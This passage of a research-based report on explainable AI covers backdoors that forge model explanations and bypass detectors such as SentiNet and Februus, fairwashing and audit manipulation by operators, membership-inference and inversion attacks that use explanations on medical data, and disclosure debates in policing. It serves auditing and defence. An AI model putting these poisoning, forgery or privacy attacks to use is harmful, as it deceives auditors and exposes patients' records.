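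The false explanation that best serves an attacker depends on the task. If a backdoor makes a detector classify malware as harmless, an unchanged explanation would still highlight the malicious code. Noppel and colleagues therefore made the explanation highlight harmless features in their test on an Android malware detector. The backdoors worked against three families of methods for explaining neural networks, and one model could hold several triggers, each with its own false explanation.

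Some defences look for backdoors by checking whether an explanation highlights a suspicious patch. Noppel's dissertation reports bypassing two of them, SentiNet and Februus. It also describes a backdoor that fools three explanation methods at once, which weakens the case for relying on agreement between methods. Methods can also disagree when none has been compromised, as the comparison of gradients and SHAP values showed.

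The dissertation describes ways for more people to mount such attacks. In 2024 Noppel and Wressnegger still called the role of poisoned training data an open question. The dissertation lists later work with Hegde that used poisoned data to manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations, so an attacker may not need to control the training itself. In another of its attacks, the attacker uses poisoned data to make the model respond to a trigger, then makes small changes to each input to forge a suitable explanation. The forgery was harder in parts of the image that the attacker had left untouched.

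### Choosing a flattering explanation

An operator can leave the model as it is and tamper with the rest of the system. In fairwashing, the operator offers a surrogate that looks fairer than the model it supposedly explains. The surrogate can do this while differing from the model on only a few decisions. Suppose a model approves 15 of 50 men (30%) and 8 of 50 women (16%). A surrogate that rejects four of those men and accepts three more women approves 11 of each. This removes the gap of 14 percentage points, and the surrogate still agrees with the model on 93 of 100 people.

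*Fairwashing* automated the search for such surrogates. Its program generates many short lists of rules and scores each on its disagreement with the model, its unfairness and its length. On US census data, a model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. The chosen rule list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. On criminal records from Florida, the gap fell from 17 points to 8, but the rule list agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people, which might make an auditor suspicious.

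Explanations of single decisions were even easier to falsify. The researchers selected 2,634 women from the census data whom the model had rejected and whose neighbourhood in the data showed a noticeable gender gap. With the strongest fairness setting, the program found a rule list for each woman that reproduced her rejection but showed no gender gap among similar people. A woman who checked this explanation against her own case would find that it matched.

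Testing fairwashed surrogates on a second group proves little, because they can also fit new people. Aïvodji and colleagues found that testing them again after the operator updates the model is unreliable too. One surrogate built for a neural network on the census data had 95% fidelity, and it also agreed with three other types of model 93% to 95% of the time. They suggest that an auditor instead measure how much choice the operator had, by setting a level of fidelity and searching for the least and most unfair surrogates that reach it. If the range is wide, the operator could have chosen surrogates that show very different levels of unfairness. The range was wider for the census data than for the Florida records.

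An operator can also choose which records to disclose. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies both operators who adjust a dataset just enough to pass a fairness audit and statistical tests that may reveal the adjustment. Since SHAP values depend on the comparison point, an operator could also try several points and report the most convenient result without stating anything false.

### What an official assessment can rely on

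Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) addressed this problem in a January 2025 white paper, aimed partly at experts working out how to apply the AI Act. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models. But it concludes that the limitations of post-hoc explanations make their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection "questionable". According to a summary by the industry network Silicon Saxony, *BSI* (2025), two of the problems are that methods disagree with one another and that people can manipulate them.

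A company under assessment may have a reason to deceive the assessor, but it has no reason to deceive itself when debugging its own model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. Whether race influences a decision depends on what would happen if race were different, and this cannot be determined from observed data without assumptions about cause and effect. Their argument concerns certifying good behaviour. An explanation that ranks race as the most important factor is still worth investigating, because an operator is unlikely to forge it.

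Auditors can test explanations much more easily when they have the model itself. They can see a detector that diverts artificial inputs, run their own explanation tools, and submit as many records as they like. A backdoor may still be invisible among millions of parameters, unless the model is simple enough to read. Even with a simple model, the operator may give auditors a different one from the one in use.

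Without the model, an auditor can ignore explanations and compare decisions across groups, but the operator may falsify those too. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates the minimum number of answers an operator must change to pass:

$$m \ge \lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \rceil$$

Here *d* is the true gap between two groups, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of people in the audit from the smaller group. For example, a model might approve 40% of the 900 men and 25% of the 100 women in an audit. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 5 points, the operator only has to approve ten more women to pass, which changes 1% of the answers.

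The auditor can include canaries, records whose true answers they already know, perhaps from using the public service. If the operator changes *m* of the *n* records in the audit, and canaries are as likely to be changed as any other record, *k* canaries will catch the operator with probability 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*. With ten changes in 1,000 records, 50 canaries give a probability of about 40%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. The auditor can do better by placing canaries where the operator would cheat. All ten changes would be among the 75 rejected women, so 20 canaries there would catch the operator more than nine times in ten, provided the operator did not recognise them. The paper's own solution is an "oblivious" protocol that stops the operator from tailoring its changes to the audit set.

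Even an honest audit can become out of date. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that every record left out of an audit gives the operator a chance to change a decision afterwards, and that some manipulation remains possible unless the auditor certifies nearly all the records the operator could manipulate. An auditor who chooses records to represent the population well also has less freedom to choose those that would block the most manipulation. The proofs describe the worst case for a single audit. Repeated checks on the deployed system could reduce the remaining manipulation, though the paper leaves the question of how much to future research.

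### A test sequence for an auditor

The order below puts the checks that depend least on the operator's honesty first.

1. Establish what is running. Ask for the model and the explanation tool, then submit the same records to the supplied copy and to the live service through an ordinary user account. If the answers differ, resolve this before going on.
2. Measure the decisions directly. Draw real records from a source the operator does not control, compare outcomes between groups, and place canaries where a dishonest operator would gain most from changing an answer.
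3. Fix the explanation methods, comparison data and other settings in writing, before seeing any results. Then recompute a sample of the explanations the operator has issued and investigate any that do not match.
4. Compare real and artificial inputs. Fit a simple model to the system's answers on real records, and set its weights beside those from LIME and SHAP. In the worked example the weight on race would be 1 by the first method and 0.05 by the second. A large difference can have innocent causes, such as features that move together, but it justifies a search of the code for a detector.
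5. Test how easily the explanation moves. Add random noise first, then run an attack that tries to change the explanation without changing the decision. Repeat the attack on the smoothed explanation, assuming that the attacker knows about the smoothing.
6. If the operator relies on a surrogate, search for others with the same fidelity and report the range of unfairness among them.
7. Look into the model's history. Clean test data cannot rule out a backdoor, so ask who trained the model, who supplied the data, and who could have replaced the file. For a high-risk system, compare it with a model trained only on vetted data.
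8. Return without notice after deployment, with new records, and repeat the first two checks.

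## Healthcare: protecting patient data and clinical judgement

Hospitals face both problems described so far. An accurate explanation can reveal information about a patient, and a false or unhelpful one can mislead the doctor who reads it. The privacy risk comes from membership inference, which shows whether a person's record was in the training data, and inversion, which recovers the record itself.

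### Working out who was in the training data

Learning that someone's record was in a model's training data reveals the most when everyone in that data has the same disease. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An attacker needs the person's record, or a good part of it, to test whether the training data contained it. An insurer that held a customer's blood results but not the diagnosis would meet this requirement.

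Explanations can reveal whether a patient's record was used to train a model, because a model usually fits its training records a little better than other patients' records. Training tends to push the training records away from the decision boundary, and several kinds of explanation show how far a record is from that boundary.

An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data if the numbers in its explanation have an unusually narrow spread, which is one sign of membership. Suppose the small model from earlier returns a probability. The gradient of that probability is (0.210, 0.105) at the input (3, 4), which scores 2, and about (0.005, 0.002) at (5, 4), which scores 6. Far from the boundary the probability hardly changes, so the numbers in the explanation are small and close together. Shokri and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this attack. According to Oksuz and colleagues,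 it worked best on raw gradients and was slightly stronger when it used every number in the explanation instead of the spread alone. Its success also varied with the number of features, the number of classes and how badly the model overfitted, which means fitting the training data so closely that it does worse on new cases.

The distance from a record to its counterfactual is a more direct measure. On the small model it is 0.89 for (3, 4) and 2.68 for (5, 4). Pawelczyk and colleagues turned this distance into a membership test and tried it with several methods of generating counterfactuals. In the strongest case that Oksuz and colleagues report, on a dataset of home-loan applicants, the attack found 5.13% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members. Random guessing would find 1% of the members at that error rate. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attacker would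 name about 61 people and be right about 51 of them. But the attack performed close to chance in several tests on census and diabetes data, so a hospital cannot judge how much its model leaks just from the fact that it provides counterfactuals.

An attacker can also use an explanation to decide what to change in a record, then observe how the model responds. Liu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers, described earlier, worked this way. Ma and colleagues adapted the idea to services that return only a label. They used feature importance to choose altered copies of a record, with a limit of 500 queries, and measured how often the label stayed the same. They also chose in advance the records that seemed easiest to expose, which made their identifications reliable but left most people untested.

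### One explanation per patient

Shokri and colleagues' test on the spread of values found no useful signal in LIME explanations. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, found one by using LIME differently. The linear model that LIME fits has a straight boundary, so the attacker can calculate the record's distance from it:

$$d = \frac{|e \cdot x + b - 0.5|}{\|e\|}$$

Here *x* is the record on the scale LIME uses, *e* holds LIME's weights, *b* is the constant term, and 0.5 is the probability at which the decision changes. With the small model's own weights and a boundary at a score of zero, the same calculation gives 2/√5, or about 0.89, which equals the distance to the counterfactual. For services that return counterfactuals, Hamdache and colleagues measured the distance between the counterfactual and the record.

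The attacker first needs a small set of records that they already know were or were not in the training data, to learn what distance separates members from non-members. About 30 records were enough for LIME, and 20 to 30 from each group for counterfactuals. A hospital that had contributed patient records to a shared model would have such a set. The attacker then needs only one ordinary request per person, so a limit on queries would do little to stop them. An older attack that located the decision boundary from labels alone needed around 2,500 queries per person to match the best attacks on confidence scores.

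The table shows how often the attack was right on three standard datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Texas-100 consists of hospital discharge records. NICE builds a counterfactual by starting from a real record with a different prediction, and Growing Spheres searches outwards from the patient's record in widening shells.

| Explanation | Purchase-100 (shopping) | Texas-100 (hospital stays) | Location (places visited) |
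|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 85% | 64% | 71% |
| NICE counterfactual | 84.8% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Wachter counterfactual | 92.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Growing Spheres counterfactual | 95.0% | 82.0% | 80.2% |

On Adult, a census dataset with only 14 features, the attack did no better than guessing. The model performed about as well on new people as on those in its training data, so the two groups had nearly the same distances.

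Failure to find an explanation can be evidence that a patient's record was used to train the model. On the hospital data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members of the training set, presumably because members were further from the decision boundary and the search stopped before reaching it. If half the candidates are members, a person for whom the search fails is a member about 84% of the time. NICE draws on a pool of real records, and if that pool is the training set, the counterfactual that one patient receives may contain values copied from another patient's file.

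The reported accuracies can mislead when few of the people tested were in the training data. Hamdache and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack does about equally well on members and non-members, so at 82% accuracy it also wrongly labels about 18% of non-members as members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. The attack correctly identifies 82 of them but also labels 1,782 non-members as members, so fewer than one in twenty of the people it identifies were in the data. This case is more realistic for a disease register that covers a small part of the population.

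Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, tested counterfactuals on brain-signal recordings (EEG). These are medical data, but the model they attacked doesn't make a medical decision; it predicts whether a person's eyes are open or closed. The attacker trained imitation models on the service's replies, used them to learn how records in the training data (members) differ from other records, and then classified the real records. Adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Precision, the share of records identified as members that really were members, rose only from 70% to 71%. Counterfactuals therefore helped the attacker find more of the members, but hardly made each identification more reliable.

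*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 explanation methods at their default settings and reports that they leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had found. The attacker uses only the explanations, not the model's predictions. Gradient-based methods leaked most, and leakage rose with overfitting and with how sensitive an explanation was to small changes in the input.

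The 74.9% figure is a worst case, because Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result, and the attacker's practice model used part of the real training set. Their first version, which drew members and non-members from the same source, found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, little better than chance. The attack became strong when the non-members used for practice came from a different source, which suggests that it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. It could still be harmful in that case, because Knolle and colleagues expect a real attacker to encounter such differences, for example between the patients of two hospitals. But the test images were everyday objects and road signs, so the size of the effect on X-rays or scans is unknown.

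### Why a good average can hide a patient at risk

An attack that always identified one patient in a hundred and guessed about the rest would have an average accuracy of only 50.5%. It would look like a failed attack, but it would seriously harm the patient it identified.

Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in seven real clinical datasets, which included X-rays, heart traces and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random selection of about half the patients. They then measured each patient's risk by comparing how confident the models were about a record when it was in the training data and when it was not. The attack was hardly better than guessing over whole datasets but almost perfect for a small group of patients, even though the researchers had taken steps to prevent overfitting.

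Larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin photographs, about one in ten patients scored 0.95 or above for exposure with the largest model and none did with the smallest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is certainty. The largest model was also by far the best at diagnosis, so a hospital that chose the smallest one to protect patient data would diagnose its patients less accurately.

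Some groups were overrepresented among the 1% most exposed emergency-department records. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared there 126% more often than in the data as a whole, Black patients 31% more often, and patients with cancer 18% more often. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) similarly found, more generally, that records far from the centre of their class are especially vulnerable, even in models that do not overfit. A plausible reason is that a patient with a rare combination of findings has few similar records in the data, so the model's output for that patient depends heavily on their own record.

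The attacks in Knolle and colleagues' study used the target model's predictions, not explanations, and needed only one query. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. A hospital can't conclude from this that explanations add to the danger, but it can conclude that an average across patients is the wrong way to find out.

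A useful test would run the same attack with and without explanations and report how many members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% and 0.1% of non-members. It would also report results separately for rare diseases and small patient groups. The 0.1% rate needs a large test because 0.1% of 1,000 non-members is a single person, so one chance error would change the result.

### Recovering a patient's record from the explanation

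Inversion can do far more harm, because the attacker doesn't need to have the patient's record already. Suppose a hospital uses the small model, 2*a* + *b* − 8, and an attacker gets another patient's SHAP values, (2, 2), from a stolen report. Each SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the feature's average.

Two explanations of the attacker's own records reveal the weights, (2, 1), as in the copying attack described earlier. They also reveal the averages. If the attacker's record (4, 5) received the SHAP values (4, 3), the averages are 4 − 4/2 = 2 and 5 − 3/1 = 2. Now the attacker can turn the stolen report back into the private record:

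$$a = 2 + \frac{2}{2} = 3, \qquad b = 2 + \frac{2}{1} = 4$$

The patient's record is (3, 4). The report contained neither number.

Rounding the SHAP values makes the attacker's estimates less precise but doesn't prevent the attack. If the hospital had rounded them to whole numbers, the attacker would still know that *a* was between 2.75 and 3.25 and that *b* was between 3.5 and 4.5. The attacker recovers the feature with the larger weight more precisely, and couldn't recover a feature with a weight of zero.

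Toma and Kikuchi proved that, for linear regression in general, an attacker with exact SHAP values can recover the input without error. Commercial services usually return approximate values for more complicated models, so Luo and colleagues tested whether a similar attack would work with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker again learned from their own inputs, then worked backwards from other people's reports. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack worked on neural networks, support vector machines and two kinds of tree model. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the attack recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones, as in the small example. In a diagnostic model, the important features are likely to be the clinically revealing ones.

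Some explanations contain the input more directly. Input×Gradient multiplies each feature by its gradient. On the small model, it gives (6, 4) for the patient at (3, 4), and anyone who knows the weights can divide by them to recover the patient's values.

Saliency maps leak information about an image in another way, because they share its layout. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct private images from a model's prediction and a saliency map. Adding the map gave better reconstructions than the prediction alone, especially when the network kept track of where each value was on the map. Having maps for several possible diagnoses, instead of only the predicted one, could improve the reconstructions further. Zhao and colleagues also trained a stand-in model to produce explanations for a service that offered none, and those explanations improved reconstruction too.

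The harm a reconstructed image could do to a patient depends on what it shows. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a blurred face may still identify someone, while a reconstruction can score highly for similarity because it gets the background right. A hospital would want to know whether a reconstructed scan reveals who the patient is or what is wrong with them, and a general similarity score doesn't measure either.

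An attacker may use a model's explanations to infer a single sensitive attribute, such as a patient's race or sex. Duddu and Boutet trained a second model to predict such attributes from explanations, using four datasets and four types of target model. The attack worked better with explanations alone than with predictions alone, and combining the two did not reliably improve it. It still worked when developers had removed the sensitive attribute from the data, because other features were correlated with it. For example, a hospital may delete HIV status from its records but leave in a prescription that only people with HIV receive. An explanation that ranks the prescription highly then reveals the patient's status.

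In all these attacks, the exposed record may belong to the patient the doctor is treating today and may never have been in the training data. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about attacks on hidden attributes, which threaten everyone who uses the explained system, not just the people whose records trained it. Training methods that stop a model from memorising people therefore do not protect this patient. Removing the names and test results from a file also does not make its SHAP values safe to share with a research partner or software supplier, because those values can reveal the test results.

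### Whether explanations help doctors notice a wrong model

Experiments so far give little sign that explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes. If explanations did help, hospitals might accept some of this risk.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease with 73% accuracy. Predictions from a good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with heat maps. Predictions from biased models, including one that predicted heart failure for patients with a high body mass index, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heat maps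 exposed the flaw by highlighting parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis, but most clinicians still followed the model.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) tested two styles of AI explanation on 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the relevant region on the image, and the other compared the image with examples. When the AI's advice was right, marking the region made it more persuasive, and physicians were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% with the examples. When the advice was wrong, neither style prevented most errors, and physicians were correct 23.6% of the time with the marked region and 26.1% with the examples.

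The effect extends beyond X-rays. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation led to worse choices than no recommendation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations increased 116 dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but the doctors were no more accurate than when they used the same system without explanations.

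All of these studies used short exercises on prepared cases. A doctor who works with one system for a year might learn to recognise a suspicious heat map, and training might also help. But an attacker who falsifies an explanation would benefit from the effect measured in the melanoma study, since a convincing explanation increases trust whether or not it is true.

### Falsified maps on medical images

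Researchers have used the method described earlier to falsify explanations in medical imaging, making small changes to the input that alter the explanation but not the prediction. Rasaee and Rivaz (2021) did this to Grad-CAM maps for breast ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, worked with chest X-rays and brain scans, and included a research prototype from a commercial supplier. Some of their alterations changed the saliency map but kept the prediction, while others changed the prediction but kept the map. In the second case, a radiologist would see a wrong prediction with a reassuring map that highlights the usual area.

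None of this work traced a case in which a false map led a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. The attacker also has to be able to alter images between the scanner and the model, and someone with that access could do harm in simpler ways, such as swapping two patients' scans. Falsifying the map would appeal mainly to an attacker who wants the error to go unnoticed when a doctor checks the result.

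Saliency maps can be wrong even when no one has tampered with them. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists and found that all seven were worse at locating disease. A hospital that investigates a misplaced map is therefore much more likely to find an ordinary error than an attack, so a real attack is easy to overlook.

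### Should validation count for more than explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model but leaves the doctor to guess what the model found there. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model detected fluid, or that it reacted to some quirk of the image. People tend to assume that the model's reason was the one they would have had themselves. The paper recommends thorough testing on patients from inside and outside the hospital as better protection than explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) draws a comparison with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did.

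*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case in favour of explainability. Models trained on records of pneumonia patients learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real in those records, but only because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. If hospitals had used such a model to decide whom to send home, some asthmatic patients could have died. Developers found the problem because one of the models consisted of rules they could read.

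Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem with the asthma rule, because those patients had received the same care and the rule would have made the predictions more accurate. Testing at another hospital might not have helped either, if that hospital also treated asthmatic patients more intensively. Validation at other hospitals can reveal flaws that differ from place to place. For example, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that X-ray models for COVID-19 lost much of their accuracy at new hospitals, and used explanations to trace the failure to markings and other features unrelated to the disease. But validation can miss a flaw that every hospital's data share, so someone has to examine what the model has learned or run a trial in which doctors act on its output.

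The two sides partly have different users of explanations in mind. Caruana's and DeGrave's cases involve developers who had time, data and access to the model, whereas the experiments with doctors involve someone deciding about one patient. For that decision, the evidence favours telling the doctor how often the model is right for similar patients over showing a heat map. Ghassemi and colleagues do not object to developers using explanations. The remaining dispute is whether patients are owed a reason regardless of its effect on accuracy, for example so that they can refuse or challenge a treatment. Accuracy studies cannot settle that question, and a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would not give patients the actual reason for its output.

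This division also helps security. If the doctor's screen shows only the prediction, the known error rates and perhaps a short reason, fewer SHAP values are stored in patient files, where an attacker could reach them.

### What medical device regulators ask for

In the US, explanation can help some clinical software avoid regulation as a medical device. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so a program that reads X-rays remains a device however good its explanations are. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* recommends meeting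 the review condition with a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, but does not call for SHAP values or gradients.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA requires evidence of safety and effectiveness but does not prescribe an explanation method. In 2024 it published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with its Canadian and British counterparts. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance. They should communicate its logic only when available, so a well-tested model that nobody can explain could still meet the principles.

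In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for performance results in relevant patient groups. Testing privacy in the same way would help reveal risks that averages hide. The FDA also lists data poisoning, model inversion and evasion among the threats to consider. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makers of devices that can connect to the internet must plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses. Neither the guidance nor the Act singles out explanations, but adding them to a device gives attackers another output they can use for model inversion, so a manufacturer would have trouble justifying a threat analysis that left them out.

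The EU's Medical Device Regulation takes a similar approach. It requires a clinical evaluation, and Annex I requires software makers to follow the state of the art in risk management, information security, verification and validation. It does not impose a general duty to explain individual outputs. The AI Act will add requirements for interpretable output and human oversight, which will apply to diagnostic devices from August 2028. Guidance issued in 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board explains how the two laws apply together, and manufacturers can cover both in one set of technical documents.

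A manufacturer preparing those documents could treat the explanation as a function of the device with its own intended use. If the explanation is meant to help radiologists reject wrong predictions, the manufacturer should test it on cases where the model is wrong and show that radiologists reject more of those predictions with the explanation than without it. The evidence from Jabbour and colleagues suggests that many heat maps would fail this test, and a manufacturer could then leave them out of the clinical display without losing any demonstrated benefit.

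## Law enforcement: explaining decisions without helping people evade them

A hospital can remove a heat map that doesn't help its doctors, but police and courts have less freedom to withhold reasons, because the people they search, charge or detain need those reasons to contest the decision. Police forces object that criminals will also learn the criteria and change whatever gives them away. The strength of that objection depends on what the system measures.

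### What disclosure costs on a small risk score

Suppose border police score air passengers to decide whose luggage to search. A passenger gets 2 points for buying the ticket with cash, 2 for making three or more one-day return trips in the past month, and 1 for an old smuggling conviction. Officers search the luggage of anyone with at least 3 points, so no single feature is enough to trigger a search.

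A smuggler can start paying by card and carry on smuggling as before. Making fewer than three trips a month is harder because it means smuggling less often, and nobody can change an old conviction.

Suppose that of 100 smugglers, 10 have all three features, 30 have cash and frequent trips, 20 have cash and a conviction, 10 have frequent trips and a conviction, and 30 have one feature or none. The table shows how many the officers would search if the police published some of the criteria and every smuggler reacted.

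| Criteria the police publish | Smugglers searched | How smugglers escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 already score too low |
| Conviction | 70 | No new escapes |
| Frequent trips | 30 | 40 more escape by travelling less often |
| Cash payment | 20 | 50 more escape by paying by card |
| All three | 0 | 50 pay by card; 20 travel less often, and 10 of those also pay by card |

Publishing the conviction loses the police no searches, and it may be what an innocent passenger most needs to know, since officers could have confused them with someone of the same name. Publishing the cash rule loses 50 searches, and the rule then picks out only honest cash payers. Publishing the trips rule loses 40 searches, but it also reduces smuggling. If each of the 50 frequent travellers cut back from four trips a month to two, they would make 100 fewer trips a month between them.

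Gangs have more options than a single smuggler. They can recruit couriers without convictions, or divide the trips among more people. They can also discover a secret rule by buying some couriers' tickets with cash and others' by card, then seeing whom the officers stop. If smugglers already suspect that cash attracts attention, many will have switched to cards. The loss of 50 searches is an upper limit because it compares smugglers who know the rule with smugglers who have no idea of it.

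*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) proposes judging claims about evasion by how closely a feature is tied to what should decide the outcome, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. Cash payment is only loosely tied to smuggling and easy to alter, and altering it can lead to wrong decisions. The paper argues that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown. But this is a legal argument about decision-making in general, and professional smugglers will put more effort into evasion than most people scored by an algorithm.

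Their later article, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), examines why organisations want secrecy. An agency may warn about gaming when it wants to hide bias or inefficiency. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore presume in favour of disclosure when outcomes differ strongly between social groups or errors fall mainly on one side, unless the agency rebuts that presumption. This would put the burden of proof on the police, who have the records needed to estimate how much harm disclosure would do. But someone outside the police would first need to see the error rates.

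Measurements of how people react to disclosure are harder to apply to policing. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, Hagenbach and Salas (2025) asked participants in an experiment to choose what to reveal to an algorithm designed to guess something about them. Information about how the algorithm worked helped them spot correlations they would otherwise have missed, but it also introduced new errors. In a field study of a poverty score in Colombia, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials received the scoring formula, household scores began to bunch just below the cut-off for benefits, a sign that people were altering the recorded answers. This supports police concerns about disclosure where somebody can easily misreport a fact. It is of little use for judging the risk with criminal records, or with features that people can alter only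 by changing their behaviour.

### Loomis: a secret formula at sentencing

Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score, treated its formula as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis, whose presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, argued that he couldn't verify its accuracy without knowing how the program weighed each factor.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that the scores did not show how COMPAS had calculated them, but it allowed courts to use them. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him. He could check the answers and dispute the scores with other evidence.

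Checking the answers would catch a wrong number of arrests, but it would not show Loomis how far the mistake had raised his score or whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. To limit the harm, the court ruled that the score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report must carry a written warning about the score's limitations. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own validation study, so a judge who read the warning still wouldn't know how often the score was wrong for people in that state.

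Northpointe could hardly have relied on the argument that explaining its risk scores would help defendants evade them. Citing the company's guide, the court noted that the scores depend largely on criminal history, which a defendant cannot change.

### SyRI: an evasion claim that nobody could check

The Dutch government kept the risk model and indicators of its SyRI system secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct to evade detection. SyRI linked files from tax, benefit and other authorities to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government described it as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing records. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not assess this description because the State had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators.

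Without the indicators, the court also could not tell whether they were easy to change, like a method of payment, or fixed, like a date of birth. The law did not require officials to tell people that the system had flagged them, although a risk report could stay on file for two years. The State could draw on 17 categories of data.

The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. Human Rights Watch (2020), which campaigned on the issue, stresses that the judges were not persuaded that the authorities needed to hide how the model worked. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations behind the case. The ruling removed the system's legal basis, but the judges did not order the State to publish its risk models, so it could still keep them secret. The legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020) explains that anyone who wanted a particular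 model had to request it through an administrative procedure.

### Passenger data: different reasons at different stages

The EU Court of Justice came closer to a general solution in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19. Under EU law, airlines send booking data to the authorities, who compare them with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which the European Commission describes as profiles drawn from past investigations and intelligence (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. One reason, according to a second Verfassungsblog (2023) article, was that people may lose effective judicial protection if the system is too opaque for anyone to understand why it flagged them.

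For systems with fixed criteria, the Court distinguished between an administrative complaint and a court case. Someone who complains to the authority must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, but the authority need not disclose the criteria themselves. If the person sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

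Under the small score, a passenger who complained would learn that a program had compared their booking and travel history with fixed criteria, but they would have to go to court to see the cash rule. Discovering the rule would therefore cost much more than if the police published it online, although a gang could afford one lawsuit and share what it learned. The judgment works best if the court can also restrict what the parties do with the information.

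### Facial recognition in American warrants

Police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least 14 people because they relied on incorrect facial recognition matches, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The main dispute in the recent American cases is over what officers told the judge who issued the warrant.

*State v. Tolbert* (2025), a decision of the Court of Appeals of Ohio, began with a murder that street cameras had recorded. Six days later, Cleveland detectives saw a man whose build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the killer's. They sent pictures of him to a regional intelligence centre, which used the facial recognition software Clearview AI and named Qeyeon Tolbert as a likely match. In its report, the centre warned officers to treat the result as a lead, verify it independently and keep it out of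 court filings. In a sworn statement, a detective told the judge that police had "received an identification" through the centre, but did not mention facial recognition.

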